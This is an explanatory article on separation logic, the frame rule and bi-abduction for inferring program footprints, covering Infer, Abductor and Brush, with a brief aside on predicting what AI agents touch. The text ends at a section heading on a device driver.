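# Bi-abduction and automatic footprint inference, for programs and for AI agents

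## What a footprint is and why one would want to infer it

The footprint of an operation is the part of the world that it reads or changes. For a line of code, that world is mostly computer memory. A larger program also touches files and network connections, and an AI agent that answers mail or books travel touches inboxes, calendars and payment accounts. The rest of the world is the operation's frame. Both words took on this sense in separation logic, a mathematical logic for reasoning about programs that John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and several colleagues developed around 2000.

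A programmer who knows a procedure's footprint can check that procedure without thinking about the rest of the program, and an administrator who knows it can grant the right permissions. But footprints are tedious to write down. Bi-abduction, which O'Hearn and three colleagues published in 2009, is a method of logical inference that works out a footprint from the code. It later became the core of Infer, an analyser that Facebook runs on its own software. More recently, researchers have tried to do something similar for AI agents, by predicting what an agent will touch.

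### Closing one of two files

Suppose a program has two open files, f1 and f2, and a procedure close(f) that closes one file. The natural short description of the procedure is that if f is open before the call, it is closed afterward. A programmer who calls close(f1) and wants to keep writing to f2 needs to know whether f2 is still open. The description doesn't settle this, because it also fits a procedure that closes both files.

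Adding "and f2 stays open" to the description of close is enough only until the program opens a third file, which needs its own clause. A full description would also need clauses for the contents of the files, the settings and everything else in the program that close doesn't affect. The list would be long even though the operation is small, and it would go out of date whenever the program grew. Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write axioms for actions, and they called it the frame problem.

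The difficulty is worse with pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. *Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) discusses a short loop that reverses a linked list, a chain of memory records in which each holds the address of the next. To prove the loop correct, one has to state that the part already reversed and the part still to come share no cells, because the loop malfunctions if they do. If there is a third list elsewhere in memory, the proof needs another clause stating that this list shares no cells with either part, even though the loop never accesses it. Each additional list makes the proof longer in the same way.

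### Triples, points-to and "and separately"

Separation logic extends a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in the 1960s. A Hoare triple `{P} C {Q}` consists of a command C, a precondition P that describes the state before C runs, and a postcondition Q that describes the state afterwards. The triple holds if, whenever C starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, it ends in a state satisfying Q. Separation logic also requires that C, when started in a state satisfying P, never faults, meaning that it never tries to access a memory cell that isn't there.

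The formula `x ↦ v`, read "x points to v", describes a memory that consists of exactly one cell, at address x, with contents v. If one treats a file as a cell whose contents are either "open" or "closed", the description of close becomes:

`{f ↦ open} close(f) {f ↦ closed}`

The Infer documentation page *Separation logic and bi-abduction* uses the same example with a generic "resource" in place of a file. The triple is stronger than the English sentence because its precondition describes a memory that holds f and nothing else. A version of close that also shut a second file would fault in that memory, because the second file has no cell there. So the triple rules out that version without mentioning any other file.

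We still need to apply this one-file triple when two files are open, and ordinary "and" (written ∧) is not enough. Older versions of Hoare's logic had a rule that let one use ∧ to add any fact to both sides of a triple, as long as the fact mentioned no variable that the command changes. Reynolds shows that this rule fails for programs with pointers. For example, a command might write 4 into the cell at x, and the added fact might be that y points to 3. If x and y are two names for the same cell, which programmers call aliasing, the enlarged triple is false because y points to 4 after the write.

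The remedy is the separating conjunction `A * B`, pronounced "A and separately B". It is true of a piece of memory if you can split that memory into two non-overlapping parts, with A true of one and B true of the other. The formula therefore rules out aliasing between the two parts. For example, `x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1` is false of every memory because the cell at x cannot be in both parts. In the list-reversal proof, a `*` between one list and the next replaces all the clauses about shared cells.

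With the star in hand, O'Hearn proposed the frame rule. From `{P} C {Q}` one may conclude `{P * F} C {Q * F}`, provided that C does not change variables that F mentions. F is the frame. The two-file case now takes two steps. First put f1 for f in the small triple:

`{f1 ↦ open} close(f1) {f1 ↦ closed}`

Then choose `f2 ↦ open` as the frame and attach it to both sides:

`{f1 ↦ open * f2 ↦ open} close(f1) {f1 ↦ closed * f2 ↦ open}`

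This is the full description the programmer wanted, including the part about f2, even though the specification of close doesn't mention f2. With three thousand files open, only F would be longer. The proviso about variables is needed because if close made the variable f2 refer to another file, a fact about "f2" before the call would concern a different file after it.

### What the frame rule assumes

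The rule assumes that operations act locally. If an operation runs safely on a small piece of state, then on a larger state that contains it, the operation can only do what it could have done on the small piece, and it leaves the extra state unchanged.

Most commands in ordinary programming languages behave this way, but some possible operations don't. In *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang give the example of a command that sets every allocated cell to zero. If a second cell is added to a one-cell memory, the command changes that cell too, so framing the second cell into a triple that is true of the one-cell memory produces a false triple. They note that one typically cannot define such a command in C or Java. A command that closes every open file would break the rule in the same way.

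Even where locality holds, the frame rule saves little work for a program that affects much of the state, because the program's footprint is large. *Context-Aware Separation Logic* (2023) proposes a variant of the rule for this situation. If we know in advance which fact F we want to preserve, we can relax the locality requirement for that F and use a smaller footprint.

O'Hearn first proposed defining a footprint as the smallest state on which a program runs without faulting, but Hongseok Yang found that this definition fails. In *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, Raza and Gardner (2009) explain why with a program that allocates a new cell, stores its address in x, and immediately frees the cell. The program runs safely on an empty memory, so by O'Hearn's definition its footprint is empty. If it starts in a memory where some cell l is already in use, however, x cannot equal l afterwards, because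 the allocator never returns an address that is in use. Framing cannot derive this fact from the triple for the empty memory. Raza and Gardner's own definition therefore counts the one-cell memories among this program's footprints too, and they prove that footprints in their sense are exactly the states that every complete specification must include.

For most purposes, "the cells that the operation reads or changes" is a good enough definition of a footprint. But in the example, the program's result depends on the cell l even though the program never reads or changes it.

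### The cost of writing footprints by hand

Small triples can be remarkably compact. One of them is enough for a procedure that frees all the elements of a linked list, however long the list is:

`{list(x)} disposelist(x) {emp}`

Here `list(x)` means that the memory is an acyclic list starting at x, and `emp` means that the memory is empty. The precondition describes the procedure's footprint exactly.

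Somebody has to know, though, that the procedure expects an acyclic list and uses no other data. The name makes this plain in a textbook example, but in a device driver that someone else wrote, with lists nested inside other lists, somebody has to read the code until the shape of every structure is clear.

As O'Hearn (2015) recounts in *From Categorical Logic to Facebook Engineering*, Smallfoot, the first verification tool for separation logic, required its user to supply a precondition and a postcondition for every procedure, and an invariant (a condition that stays true each time round) for every loop. Later tools inferred the loop invariants, but preconditions were harder to infer, and for a while users still wrote them by hand. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2011) write in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* that before they could run their earlier tool, SpaceInvader,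 they had to write preconditions for the program, which meant "studying a program for days or weeks".

That is a recollection, not a measurement, and it comes from people who were proposing a remedy. But they had built SpaceInvader, so an ordinary programmer would presumably have needed longer. They thought any similar tool would cause the same delay. The programs were also small. Analyses that look this deeply into data structures had mostly handled tens or hundreds of lines of code and, after much effort, a restricted family of programs of up to 10,000 lines. Nobody was going to have experts spend weeks reading each piece of a code base with millions of lines, and then do it again after every change.

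The older tools also analysed whole programs, so a programmer could not use them on a half-written one. Inferred footprints offered a way around this. If every procedure has a description of its footprint, a tool can analyse the procedures one at a time, without the code that calls them.

### Erring on one side or the other

No algorithm can compute footprints perfectly for all programs, so Calcagno and colleagues aim for a good approximation. An approximation can err in two directions, and the direction strongly affects how one can use the result.

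A small program from the lecture slides of Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, illustrates the difference. It starts with y equal to 0 and sets y to 42 if x is even, so it ends with either x even and y equal to 42, or x odd and y equal to 0.

An over-approximation covers every outcome that can happen and perhaps some that can't. For example, "afterwards y is 0 or 42" covers both real outcomes, but also the case where x is 1 and y is 42, which never occurs. Hoare triples over-approximate, so they suit proofs of correctness. If the enlarged set of outcomes contains nothing bad, the program is safe. If it contains a bad outcome that never occurs, the programmer gets a false alarm.

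An under-approximation describes only states the program can reach, and may leave some out. "Afterwards x is even and y is 42" is an example, because the program can reach every such state, but the description omits the states where x is odd. In 2020 O'Hearn built a logic on under-approximations to prove that bugs exist. Any bad state inside an under-approximation is a real bug, but bugs outside it go unnoticed.

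Suppose an administrator uses an inferred footprint as a program's list of permissions. If the footprint is an over-approximation, the program will run, but it will also hold permissions that it never uses and that an attacker might. If it is an under-approximation, the program gets no unnecessary permissions, but it will stop if it takes a rare branch that needs a file missing from the list.

### Two questions

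For ordinary code, there is good reason to hope that a machine can compute the footprint, so that nobody has to write it. The text of a procedure determines which operations it can perform, and each basic operation has its own small triple from which the inference can start.

Would footprint inference also work for an AI agent that acts through tools, such as a language model that reads a request and then decides, call by call, which messages to open and which files to edit? There may be no program text to analyse before the agent starts. Its tools may also not act locally. For example, a tool that archives every unread message is like the command that sets every cell to zero.

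## How bi-abduction computes a procedure's footprint

The method that Calcagno, Distefano, O'Hearn and Yang published in 2009, and in full in 2011, uses symbolic execution, which runs through a procedure's code while tracking a formula about memory instead of actual memory contents. It starts from `emp`, as if the procedure needed no memory. At a line that needs a cell the formula doesn't provide, an ordinary verifier would report an error and stop. This method instead works out which extra memory would have let the line run safely, adds it to the procedure's precondition, and continues. When the code ends, the precondition describes the memory that the procedure turned out to need.

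How close the computed footprint comes to the real one depends on how the analysis chooses each missing piece and how it handles branches and loops.

### Abduction

Working out what would have let the line succeed is abduction. The philosopher Charles Peirce introduced the term in his writings on the scientific process to distinguish forming a hypothesis from deduction, which derives consequences, and induction, which generalises from cases. Someone who knows that rain makes grass wet, and finds the grass wet, abduces that it rained. The hypothesis may be false, since a sprinkler would explain the wet grass equally well.

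In logic, abduction means finding a formula M that, together with an assumption A, implies a goal G that A does not imply on its own. Useless answers always exist, such as G itself or a contradiction, which implies everything. People who use abduction therefore require M to be consistent with A, often restrict it to a limited vocabulary, and prefer an M that contains just enough to reach G.

The version for separation logic replaces "and" with the separating conjunction:

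`A * M ⊢ G`

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". Because of the star, M has to describe memory separate from the memory A describes. If a procedure begins with `close(f1)`, then A is `emp`, G is `close`'s precondition `f1 ↦ open`, and the sensible M is `f1 ↦ open`. The procedure's caller therefore has to supply f1, already open.

### Solving for two unknowns

At most calls the state lacks something that the called procedure needs, and also contains something that the called procedure doesn't touch. Bi-abduction solves for both:

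`A * ?anti-frame ⊢ G * ?frame`

Here A is the state just before the call and G is the precondition of the procedure being called. The anti-frame is the memory that the call needs but A lacks. The frame is the memory in A that the call does not access.

Calcagno and colleagues illustrate this with a small C procedure:

```
struct node *q(struct node *y) {
    struct node *x, *z;
    x = malloc(sizeof(struct node));  x->tl = 0;
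    z = malloc(sizeof(struct node));  z->tl = 0;
    foo(x, y);
    foo(x, z);
    return x;
}
```

We don't have the code of foo. We have its summary, which is the set of pre/post specifications that the analyser has stored for it, and in this case the summary is a single triple:

`{list(x) * list(y)} foo(x, y) {list(x)}`

A procedure that joins the second list onto the end of the first would fit this description.

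Suppose that malloc, which allocates a new cell, always succeeds. Starting from `emp`, the two allocations give `x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil`, which describes two separate cells that each hold nil, the null pointer that marks the end of a list. Then comes the first call to foo, and with it this question:

`x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil * ?anti-frame ⊢ list(x) * list(y) * ?frame`

A single cell that holds nil is a list of length one, so `x ↦ nil` implies `list(x)`. Nothing on the left implies `list(y)`, so `list(y)` is the anti-frame. Nothing on the right uses the cell at z, so the frame is `z ↦ nil`.

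The anti-frame `list(y)` becomes q's precondition, because q never builds a list at y and so has to receive one from its caller. The frame rule adds the frame `z ↦ nil` to foo's postcondition, `list(x)`, so the state after the call is `list(x) * z ↦ nil`.

The call `foo(x, z)` needs `list(x) * list(z)`. The state already supplies exactly that, so the anti-frame and the frame are both `emp`, and `list(x)` is left over afterwards. If we write ret for the value that q returns, the result is:

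`{list(y)} q(y) {list(ret)}`

The cells at x and z don't appear in the precondition, since q allocates them itself. The triple covers only the memory that q takes from its caller.

### Why the anti-frame can go back to the start

The frame rule justifies adding `list(y)` to the precondition even though the analysis has already run through the allocations without it. The allocations take `emp` to `x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil`, and they would do the same if any separate memory were present.

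Brotherston, Gorogiannis and Kanovich (2016), in *Biabduction (and Related Problems) in Array Separation Logic*, write out the general pattern for two pieces of code that run one after the other. Suppose we have `{A'} C1 {A}` and `{B} C2 {B'}`, but A does not entail B, so the triples don't fit together. Solve `A * X ⊢ B * Y` for an anti-frame X and a frame Y. Then:

1. Framing X onto C1 gives `{A' * X} C1 {A * X}`.
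2. Framing Y onto C2 gives `{B * Y} C2 {B' * Y}`.
3. Since `A * X` entails `B * Y`, the two now join into `{A' * X} C1; C2 {B' * Y}`.

One example is a C function that inserts a k-character message at the front of an n-character buffer. It moves the buffer's old contents k places to the right, then copies the message into the gap. The move touches only the buffer, while the copy touches the message and the first k cells of the buffer. When bi-abduction joins the two steps, the message is the missing part that must be added to the precondition, and the other n − k cells of the buffer are the frame. The combined precondition is the message plus the whole buffer, as expected.

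When something turns out to be missing, Calcagno and colleagues continue the analysis from that line. This also saves work, because restarting the analysis with a larger precondition each time would repeat everything up to that line. They concede, though, that restarting would be better for some programs with branches.

The proviso that the command must not change variables that the frame mentions causes some trouble. A loop may have moved x along a list by the time the analysis finds something missing, and then a formula about x means one thing at that line and another at the start. So the analysis gives the initial value of each parameter its own name, written with a capital letter, which no line of the program can change. It then tries to express every anti-frame in terms of these names. Sometimes that is impossible:

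```
void cannot_verify(int x) {
    int y = f(x);
    g(y);
}
```

Suppose g requires a nonzero argument and the summary of f doesn't restrict what f returns. The call to g therefore needs y to be nonzero, but y has no value when the procedure starts, and no precondition on x implies that y will be nonzero. The analysis finds no specification for this procedure, even if f never returns zero in practice.

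### How the search works

The search for an anti-frame uses a deliberately small language of formulas called symbolic heaps. A symbolic heap consists of equalities and inequalities between variables, together with cells and list segments joined by `*`. The list segment `ls(x, y)` is a chain of cells that starts at x and ends with a pointer to y. So `list(x)` is the same as `ls(x, nil)`, and `ls(x, x)` may be empty.

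Full separation logic has a connective, the separating implication, that lets one write "whatever memory would produce G if one added it to A". That formula is always a correct answer to the abduction problem, but it never helps because it only restates the problem. The small language rules it out by omitting the connective.

The algorithm shrinks the goal step by step, trying its rules in a fixed order:

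- Remove any part of the goal that holds of the empty memory, such as `ls(z, z)`.
- If the known state and the goal both have a cell at the same address, cancel the two cells and record that their contents are equal.
- If the goal has a list segment that starts where a known cell or segment starts, subtract the known part from the front of it. In the reverse case, where the goal needs a cell and the known state has a list segment, assume that the segment isn't empty and take its first cell.
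- Move whatever is left in the goal to the anti-frame, unless it would contradict the known state.

For example, suppose the known state is `x ↦ z` and the goal is `ls(x, z) * ls(y, nil) * true`. The final `true` stands for any further memory, so unused cells don't block the search.

```
known: x ↦ z    goal: ls(x, z) * ls(y, nil) * true
subtract        goal: ls(z, z) * ls(y, nil) * true
remove          goal: ls(y, nil) * true
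missing         anti-frame: ls(y, nil)
```

The algorithm tries to remove parts of the goal before moving them to the anti-frame. In the reverse order, the answer would be `ls(z, z) * ls(y, nil)`, which could require the caller to supply an unnecessary loop of cells. The algorithm also has to cancel matching cells early. Suppose the known state is `x ↦ y` and the goal is `x ↦ X * ls(X, nil)`, where X is a placeholder in the summary of the called procedure. Cancelling the cells at x shows that X is y, so the missing piece is a list that starts at y. A cruder search would put `x ↦ X` into the anti-frame, and the precondition would then require two separate cells at address x, which is impossible.

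After abduction finds the anti-frame, a separate, older procedure computes the frame. Assuming each call to the ordinary theorem prover takes linear time, the abduction step takes time cubic in the size of the problem in the worst case, though it is usually faster.

### Two names for one cell

The algorithm misses some solutions in exchange for speed. Suppose the known state is `x ↦ 3` and the goal is `y ↦ 3 * true`. The algorithm returns `y ↦ 3` as the missing cell. It never considers that x and y might be the same address, in which case nothing is missing. If `* true` is dropped from the goal, the only solution is that x and y are equal, and the algorithm finds no solution.

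Calcagno and colleagues give several reasons for this deliberate omission. Comparing every pair of pointers would create formulas with many "or" branches, and limiting these is essential for performance. In proofs by hand or by machine, the case where the two pointers are equal rarely matters. When it does matter, the program itself usually tests whether they are equal, so the analysis considers each case separately.

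This is sensible engineering, but it can make the inferred footprint stricter than necessary. If a procedure reads the cell at x and then the cell at y without comparing the two pointers, the inferred precondition requires two separate cells. The procedure would also run safely if x and y pointed to the same cell, but a caller that passes the same pointer twice can't use the summary.

### Which answer is best

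An abduction problem has many solutions, so Calcagno and colleagues define when one is better than another. Roughly, M is better than M' if every memory that satisfies M' contains a part that satisfies M, but not the reverse. If neither is better by this test, the logically stronger one is better. For example, `ls(y, nil)` is better than `ls(y, nil) * z ↦ nil`, which requires an unnecessary extra cell. Bi-abduction compares anti-frames first and uses frames only to break ties, because the anti-frame becomes part of the precondition.

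They prove that a best solution always exists, but the formula for it uses the separating implication and doesn't show explicitly what memory is missing. No automatic prover of the time could handle such formulas. For a language with only single cells and no lists, an algorithm can write out the best solution as explicit alternatives, which cover both possibilities for the x and y above. Their analyser still uses the fast search.

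Calcagno and colleagues wrote that abduction is at least as difficult as entailment, the ordinary question of whether A implies G. Brotherston and colleagues replaced lists with arrays, which are contiguous blocks of memory, and in their logic bi-abduction is probably easier than entailment. Bi-abduction there belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and is as hard as anything in that class. Entailment is at least as hard as every problem in a class called Π₂ᵖ, which contains NP and which most theorists believe to be larger.

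This is odd, because checking an answer to a bi-abduction problem seems to require checking an entailment. But an entailment has to hold for every layout of the arrays in memory that A allows, while a bi-abduction solver may pick one. It does so by putting all the array endpoints and cell addresses in a consistent order and writing that order into the anti-frame. The missing arrays can then be calculated quickly. Brotherston and colleagues prove that a solution exists exactly when such an order exists.

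The two claims are easier to reconcile if we distinguish finding the best anti-frame from finding any consistent one. A solver that always returned the best anti-frame would also decide entailment, because A entails G exactly when the best anti-frame is `emp`. Finding any consistent anti-frame is easier, but the resulting precondition can be narrower. For example, a precondition that fixes the order of the arrays in memory doesn't cover callers whose arrays are in a different order. The fast search for lists also loses generality when it ignores aliasing.

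### The list-freeing loop

Straight-line code only needs the steps so far. Loops need something more, because the analysis can't know in advance how many times a loop will run. The standard example frees every cell of a list:

```
free_list(x):
    while x is not nil:
        old := x
        x := contents of the cell at x
        free(old)
```

Write X for the initial value of x, and start with `emp`. In the first round, moving x along the list means reading the cell at X, so the analysis abduces that there is such a cell, with some contents X'. The loop then frees this cell, and x is now X'. In the next round the cell at X' is missing, and so on:

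```
1 round:    X ↦ X'
2 rounds:   X ↦ X' * X' ↦ X''
3 rounds:   X ↦ X' * X' ↦ X'' * X'' ↦ X'''
```

Each precondition is right for the number of rounds it covers, and this can go on forever. To stop it, the analysis applies an abstraction, which is a rule that replaces a detailed formula with a more general one. Here two linked cells become a list segment of unspecified length, provided that nothing else points to the place where they join:

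```
2 rounds:   X ↦ X' * X' ↦ X''        becomes   ls(X, X'')
3 rounds:   ls(X, X'') * X'' ↦ X'''  becomes   ls(X, X''')
```

After the third round, the formula is the same as after the second except for the name of the end point, so further rounds would find nothing new. The loop exits when x is nil, which makes the end point nil as well. The precondition is therefore `ls(X, nil)`, or `list(x)`. This is the same precondition that section 1 gave for a procedure that frees a list, but here the analysis inferred it automatically.

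However, the abstraction step is a guess when it is applied to a precondition. Older analyses apply the same rule to the state the program has reached, where it is sound because two linked cells are a list segment and the analysis only discards the length. In a precondition, the analysis uses the rule to generalize from the loop running safely for two rounds when given two cells to the loop running safely on a list of any length. This is induction in Peirce's sense, and the conclusion may be wrong.

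Calcagno and colleagues defend the guess on the grounds that programs rarely work on lists of length two or three and then fail on lists of length four or five. But the guess is wrong for the procedure `needs_even_list(x)`, which walks along a list two cells at a time and checks for the end only before each pair of steps, so it crashes on lists of odd length. Because the abstraction discards the length, the analysis proposes a precondition that allows every non-empty list. One could add a predicate for lists of even length, but then some other program would cause the same trouble. No choice of predicates works for all programs, because the general problem is undecidable.

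### PreGen and PostGen

Because of such errors, the full method has two phases. The first algorithm, PreGen, uses bi-abduction and abstraction to produce candidate preconditions. The second, PostGen, runs the procedure again from each candidate and discards those that fail this check. Infer's documentation compares the process to how a person might understand a program, by abducing what it needs and then deducing what follows.

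PreGen keeps a list of places in the code still to explore, and for each one it stores the precondition so far and the current state. At every call it solves a bi-abduction problem, adds the anti-frame to the precondition, and abstracts both the precondition and the state. Because it is designed to find preconditions, it makes some choices that an ordinary analysis wouldn't.

If a called procedure's summary contains several specifications, PreGen tries all of them. Suppose `safe_reset(y)` accepts either a null pointer or a pointer to a cell. PreGen finds both preconditions for a procedure that calls `safe_reset`. An ordinary analysis would stop at the first specification that fits, the one for null, and the calling procedure would appear to work only on null pointers.

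PreGen also treats a branch condition as a requirement where it can. For example, `if (x != 0) { x->tl = 42; }` writes to a cell only if x isn't null. PreGen records two preconditions, one in which x points to a cell and one in which x is null and no memory is needed. Without this treatment it would record only the first, and the footprint would seem to include a cell even for callers that pass null.

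PreGen keeps only preconditions from which the procedure can reach its end. If a procedure loops forever when x is 0, PreGen reports "x is not 0" as the precondition, although running it with x equal to 0 would cause no memory error. So the inferred footprints tend to leave out runs that never finish.

PostGen is an ordinary forward analysis that may compute frames but may not abduce anything, and it rejects a candidate if some call lacks what it needs. This removes the non-empty lists proposed for `needs_even_list`, leaving only the empty list. PostGen also removes unsafe candidates that arise from branches. Suppose `nondet_example(x, y)` writes a 0 to either the cell at x or the cell at y, depending on something the arguments don't determine, such as whether malloc succeeds. PreGen follows each branch separately and proposes `x ↦ –` (a cell at x with any contents) and `y ↦ –`. PostGen rejects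 both, because a procedure that has only one of the cells crashes if it takes the other branch. No specification is left, although `x ↦ – * y ↦ –` is safe and running PreGen again on its own output would find it. Abductor, the prototype in which Calcagno and colleagues implemented the method, has some options for rerunning PreGen this way.

### From one procedure to a whole program

Analysing a call requires the called procedure's summary, so the analysis works from the bottom up. The most basic operations have hand-written triples, such as `{x ↦ –} free(x) {emp}`. The analysis starts with the procedures that call only these operations, then moves to their callers, and so on up the call tree. It handles mutually recursive procedures as a group.

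Such an analysis is compositional, meaning it computes the result for a whole from the results for its parts, without needing the callers. After a change to one procedure, the summaries of procedures that don't depend on it remain valid. If the analysis fails on one procedure, for example because the formulas can't describe a data structure it uses, it can still succeed on others. Calcagno and colleagues call this "graceful imprecision", and it allowed them to run Abductor on a code base of over three million lines.

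### What the soundness theorem promises

Suppose that the analysis of a procedure finishes and returns some pairs of a precondition P and possible postconditions Q1 to Qk. The soundness theorem states that each pair is a true triple:

`{P} procedure {Q1 ∨ … ∨ Qk}`

The symbol ∨ means "or". As in section 1, this includes the guarantee that no run from a state satisfying P commits a memory fault. The proof depends on PostGen, which uses only valid rules of the logic, and not on PreGen. A bad guess by PreGen can therefore make the analysis miss a specification, but it can't produce a false one.

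The theorem covers only sequential programs without calls through function pointers, and it assumes that the triples for the basic operations and the called procedures are true.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the analysis will return anything, since an empty result satisfies it trivially. In the formal version, an empty result means "anything may happen, including a memory fault", which over-approximates every procedure. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the procedure terminates, that P is as small as possible, or that the preconditions together cover every safe starting state. The summary over-approximates what can happen from the states it covers, but it may leave out safe states, as with the procedure that reads x and then y.

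### Smallest safe states

For a sequence of operations in straight-line code, Calcagno and colleagues define the safe states as those that cause no memory fault when the sequence runs from them, and the footprint as the smallest safe states. They prove that the inferred precondition describes exactly this footprint, as long as the prover always returns the best anti-frame and the precondition of each basic operation identifies its cells unambiguously.

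This definition differs from the one Raza and Gardner recommend. On their counterexample from section 1, the program that allocates a cell and immediately frees it, bi-abduction finds nothing missing at either step and returns `emp` as both precondition and postcondition. That triple is true but incomplete, since it leaves out which addresses x can't hold.

Raza and Gardner's repair is to check, for each state, whether the program's behaviour on smaller states already determines its behaviour there. Framing the behaviour on a smaller state gives an upper limit on the possible outcomes in a larger one. A state is a footprint if all these limits together still allow outcomes that can't occur there. For the allocate-and-free program, a memory with the single cell l is a footprint, because the limit from the empty memory allows x to be any address, but x can't actually be l. A memory with two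 cells isn't a footprint, because the limits from the two one-cell memories inside it already exclude both addresses.

They prove that these footprints are enough for a complete specification if memory can't be split into smaller pieces forever. Ordinary memory meets this condition. Some refinements of separation logic don't, such as those in which a program can hold a fraction of the permission to a cell and read the cell with any fraction, however small. Reading then has no smallest complete specification, because the required fraction can always be made smaller.

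Changing the model of memory can also make the smallest safe states the right footprints. Raza and Gardner do this by treating the set of all unused addresses as a resource that a program must hold to allocate or free anything. Every program that allocates memory then has this set in its footprint, which seems reasonable, since allocation depends on which addresses are free.

None of this is a serious loss for an analysis that looks for memory errors, because the triple with the empty memory still guarantees that the allocate-and-free program runs safely in any larger memory. The triple omits a fact about the result, which matters more to someone who wants to know everything that could influence a procedure, not just what it needs to run.

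### Checking the guess inside the loop

The two phases take time because each must analyze every loop repeatedly until the formula stops changing. This takes at least two passes per phase, so each loop needs at least four in all, and nested loops multiply the number. *Compositional Shape Analysis with Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (Sextl, Rogalewicz and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs only one phase.

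On the list-freeing loop it works as follows. The analysis runs the loop body once, starting from `emp`, and abduces the cell `X ↦ ℓ`. Afterwards x equals ℓ and the cell is gone. The analysis then separates the memory that lies between the old and the new value of x, which belongs to the structure that the loop walks along, from any other memory that the body used, such as a running total. It joins two copies of the walked part end to end and abstracts them into a list segment. From this it builds a candidate for the loop invariant, the condition that should hold before every round:

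```
supplied by the caller:   ls(X, ℓ) * ls(ℓ, nil)
now:                      x = ℓ, with ls(ℓ, nil) in memory
```

The caller supplied the whole list, and the loop has freed the part it has already processed, so only the rest remains. The analysis runs the body once more from this state, with abduction switched off. If the body needs memory that the state doesn't include, or if the resulting state doesn't satisfy the candidate invariant, the attempt fails. Otherwise the candidate is an invariant. Adding the exit condition, that x is nil, yields `{list(x)} free_list(x) {emp}`.

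The analysis still guesses when it generalizes from one round of the loop to all rounds, and it can fail to find a precondition that exists. But it immediately tests the guess against one run of the loop body, so it never uses a wrong precondition outside the loop.

The new method also keeps information that the old abstraction discards. Consider a procedure that skips the first two cells of a list and then walks along the rest. The old method merges everything into "a non-empty list". This includes one-cell lists, on which the procedure isn't safe, so the method finds no specification. Sextl and colleagues treat the loop as a separate procedure whose footprint is a list starting at the third cell, so the first two cells stay out of the abstraction.

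Shared abduction handles branches by keeping one precondition for all the states that the program may have reached from the same start. When one state needs a resource it lacks, the analysis adds that resource to the precondition and to all the other states. In `nondet_example`, the branch that writes to x adds `x ↦ –` and the other branch adds `y ↦ –`, so the resulting precondition is `x ↦ – * y ↦ –`, which is safe. If the arguments determine which branch the program takes, the analysis splits the precondition into cases instead, as before.

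A footprint inferred by shared abduction can be larger than what any single run touches. Each run of `nondet_example` writes to one cell, but the precondition requires two. When the pointers are distinct, both cells are necessary because the branch a run will take can't be known in advance.

Sextl and colleagues built the method into Broom, a research analyser for low-level C code, and called the result Brush. Brush gave correct results on all 73 small test programs, compared with 64 for Broom and 18 for Abductor. The programs were mostly Broom's own tests, but the researchers wrote some to exercise the new techniques, so the comparison favours Brush. The number of passes is more informative because it covers only programs with loops that both Brush and Broom could handle. Brush needed 39 passes over 19 loops, and Broom needed 121.

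Brush works only on lists and similar structures, doesn't handle recursive procedures, and doesn't yet scale to large code bases. Its shared abduction is also greedy, settling what one branch needs before moving to the next. Tri-abduction, an alternative, solves for two branches together and could find better preconditions, but no tool had implemented it when Sextl and colleagues wrote.

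## Abductor on list programs, a device driver and the Linux kernel

Calcagno and colleagues ran Abductor on textbook list procedures, a Windows device driver and 13 complete open-source programs, the largest of which was the Linux kernel. A reader can easily check whether the inferred footprint is right only for the textbook procedures. The driver results can be compared with an earlier analysis. For the large programs, the main result is the number of procedures that received a usable specification.

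### Thirteen list programs

The small programs perform standard operations on linked lists, such as copying, reversing, searching and freeing. Earlier tools could already prove programs like these safe if a person wrote the precondition, so Calcagno and colleagues knew their formulas were adequate. The experiment tested whether PreGen, the phase that guesses preconditions, could replace the person.

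Abductor found safe preconditions for 12 of the 13 programs. PreGen proposed 150 candidates in total, and PostGen, the checking phase, rejected 30, all for merge.c. For the other 12 programs, generalizing from a few cells to a list of any length produced no unsafe candidates.

Two of the programs show how closely the inferred footprints follow what the code does. The program append.c joins list y to the end of list x, and append-dispose.c does the same and then frees the joined list. Abductor inferred these preconditions:

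```
append.c:          ls(x, nil)
append-dispose.c:  ls(x, nil) * ls(y, nil)
```

To append y, the procedure walks to the last cell of x and stores the address y there. It never accesses the cells of y, so they don't appear in the precondition, and the procedure would run safely even if y were an invalid address. The program append-dispose.c also frees the joined list, which requires visiting every cell, so its precondition includes both lists.

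Some earlier analyses passed a called procedure every cell reachable from its arguments. For append.c this would include all of y, although the procedure doesn't read or change any of it. With the smaller footprint, an analysis of the caller doesn't have to prove that y is a proper list, and anything it has already proved about y still holds after the call, by the frame rule.

Similarly, for a procedure that deletes the element with a given value, Abductor found one precondition for when the value is in the list and another for when it isn't. The first covers only the part of the list up to and including the matching element, and the second covers the whole list.

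Abductor found the right precondition for a procedure that walks once around a circular list, even though its search for anti-frames does not account for the possibility that two pointers are equal. In a circular list, the last cell points back to the first. The procedure's loop stops when the current pointer equals the starting pointer, and PreGen turned this test into a requirement that the list lead back to its start. This fits the defence that Calcagno and colleagues gave for ignoring aliasing, that programs usually test for it when it matters.

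### Why merge.c failed

The procedure in merge.c combines two sorted lists into one. Suppose x holds 1, 2 and 3, and y holds 5, 6 and 7. The procedure takes the three cells of x, finds that x has run out, and attaches y to the end. It has read all of x but only the first cell of y, so for this run it doesn't matter where the link in that cell points.

Abductor correctly inferred that such a run reads only one list to the end. But its formulas don't record the numbers in the cells, so they couldn't express that the run left y early because 5 is greater than 3. Abductor still generalised and proposed preconditions in which one list ends in nil and the other may end in any value. With different numbers, the procedure would follow the second list past its last cell and crash, so PostGen discarded every candidate.

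A safe precondition for merge.c, `list(x) * list(y)`, is easy to write by hand. Calcagno and colleagues used it in the 2009 version of their paper as the given precondition of a procedure called merge, in the example that explains bi-abduction. But merging stops as soon as one list runs out, so one can't tell from a single run that both lists must end properly. The procedure needs more cells than it touches in any one run, unlike append.c, where the cells touched in one run are enough to make every run safe.

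Calcagno and colleagues describe this as a highly controlled study of extremely simple programs. They add that, a few years earlier, analysing such programs with a user-supplied precondition was enough for a research paper.

### A device driver

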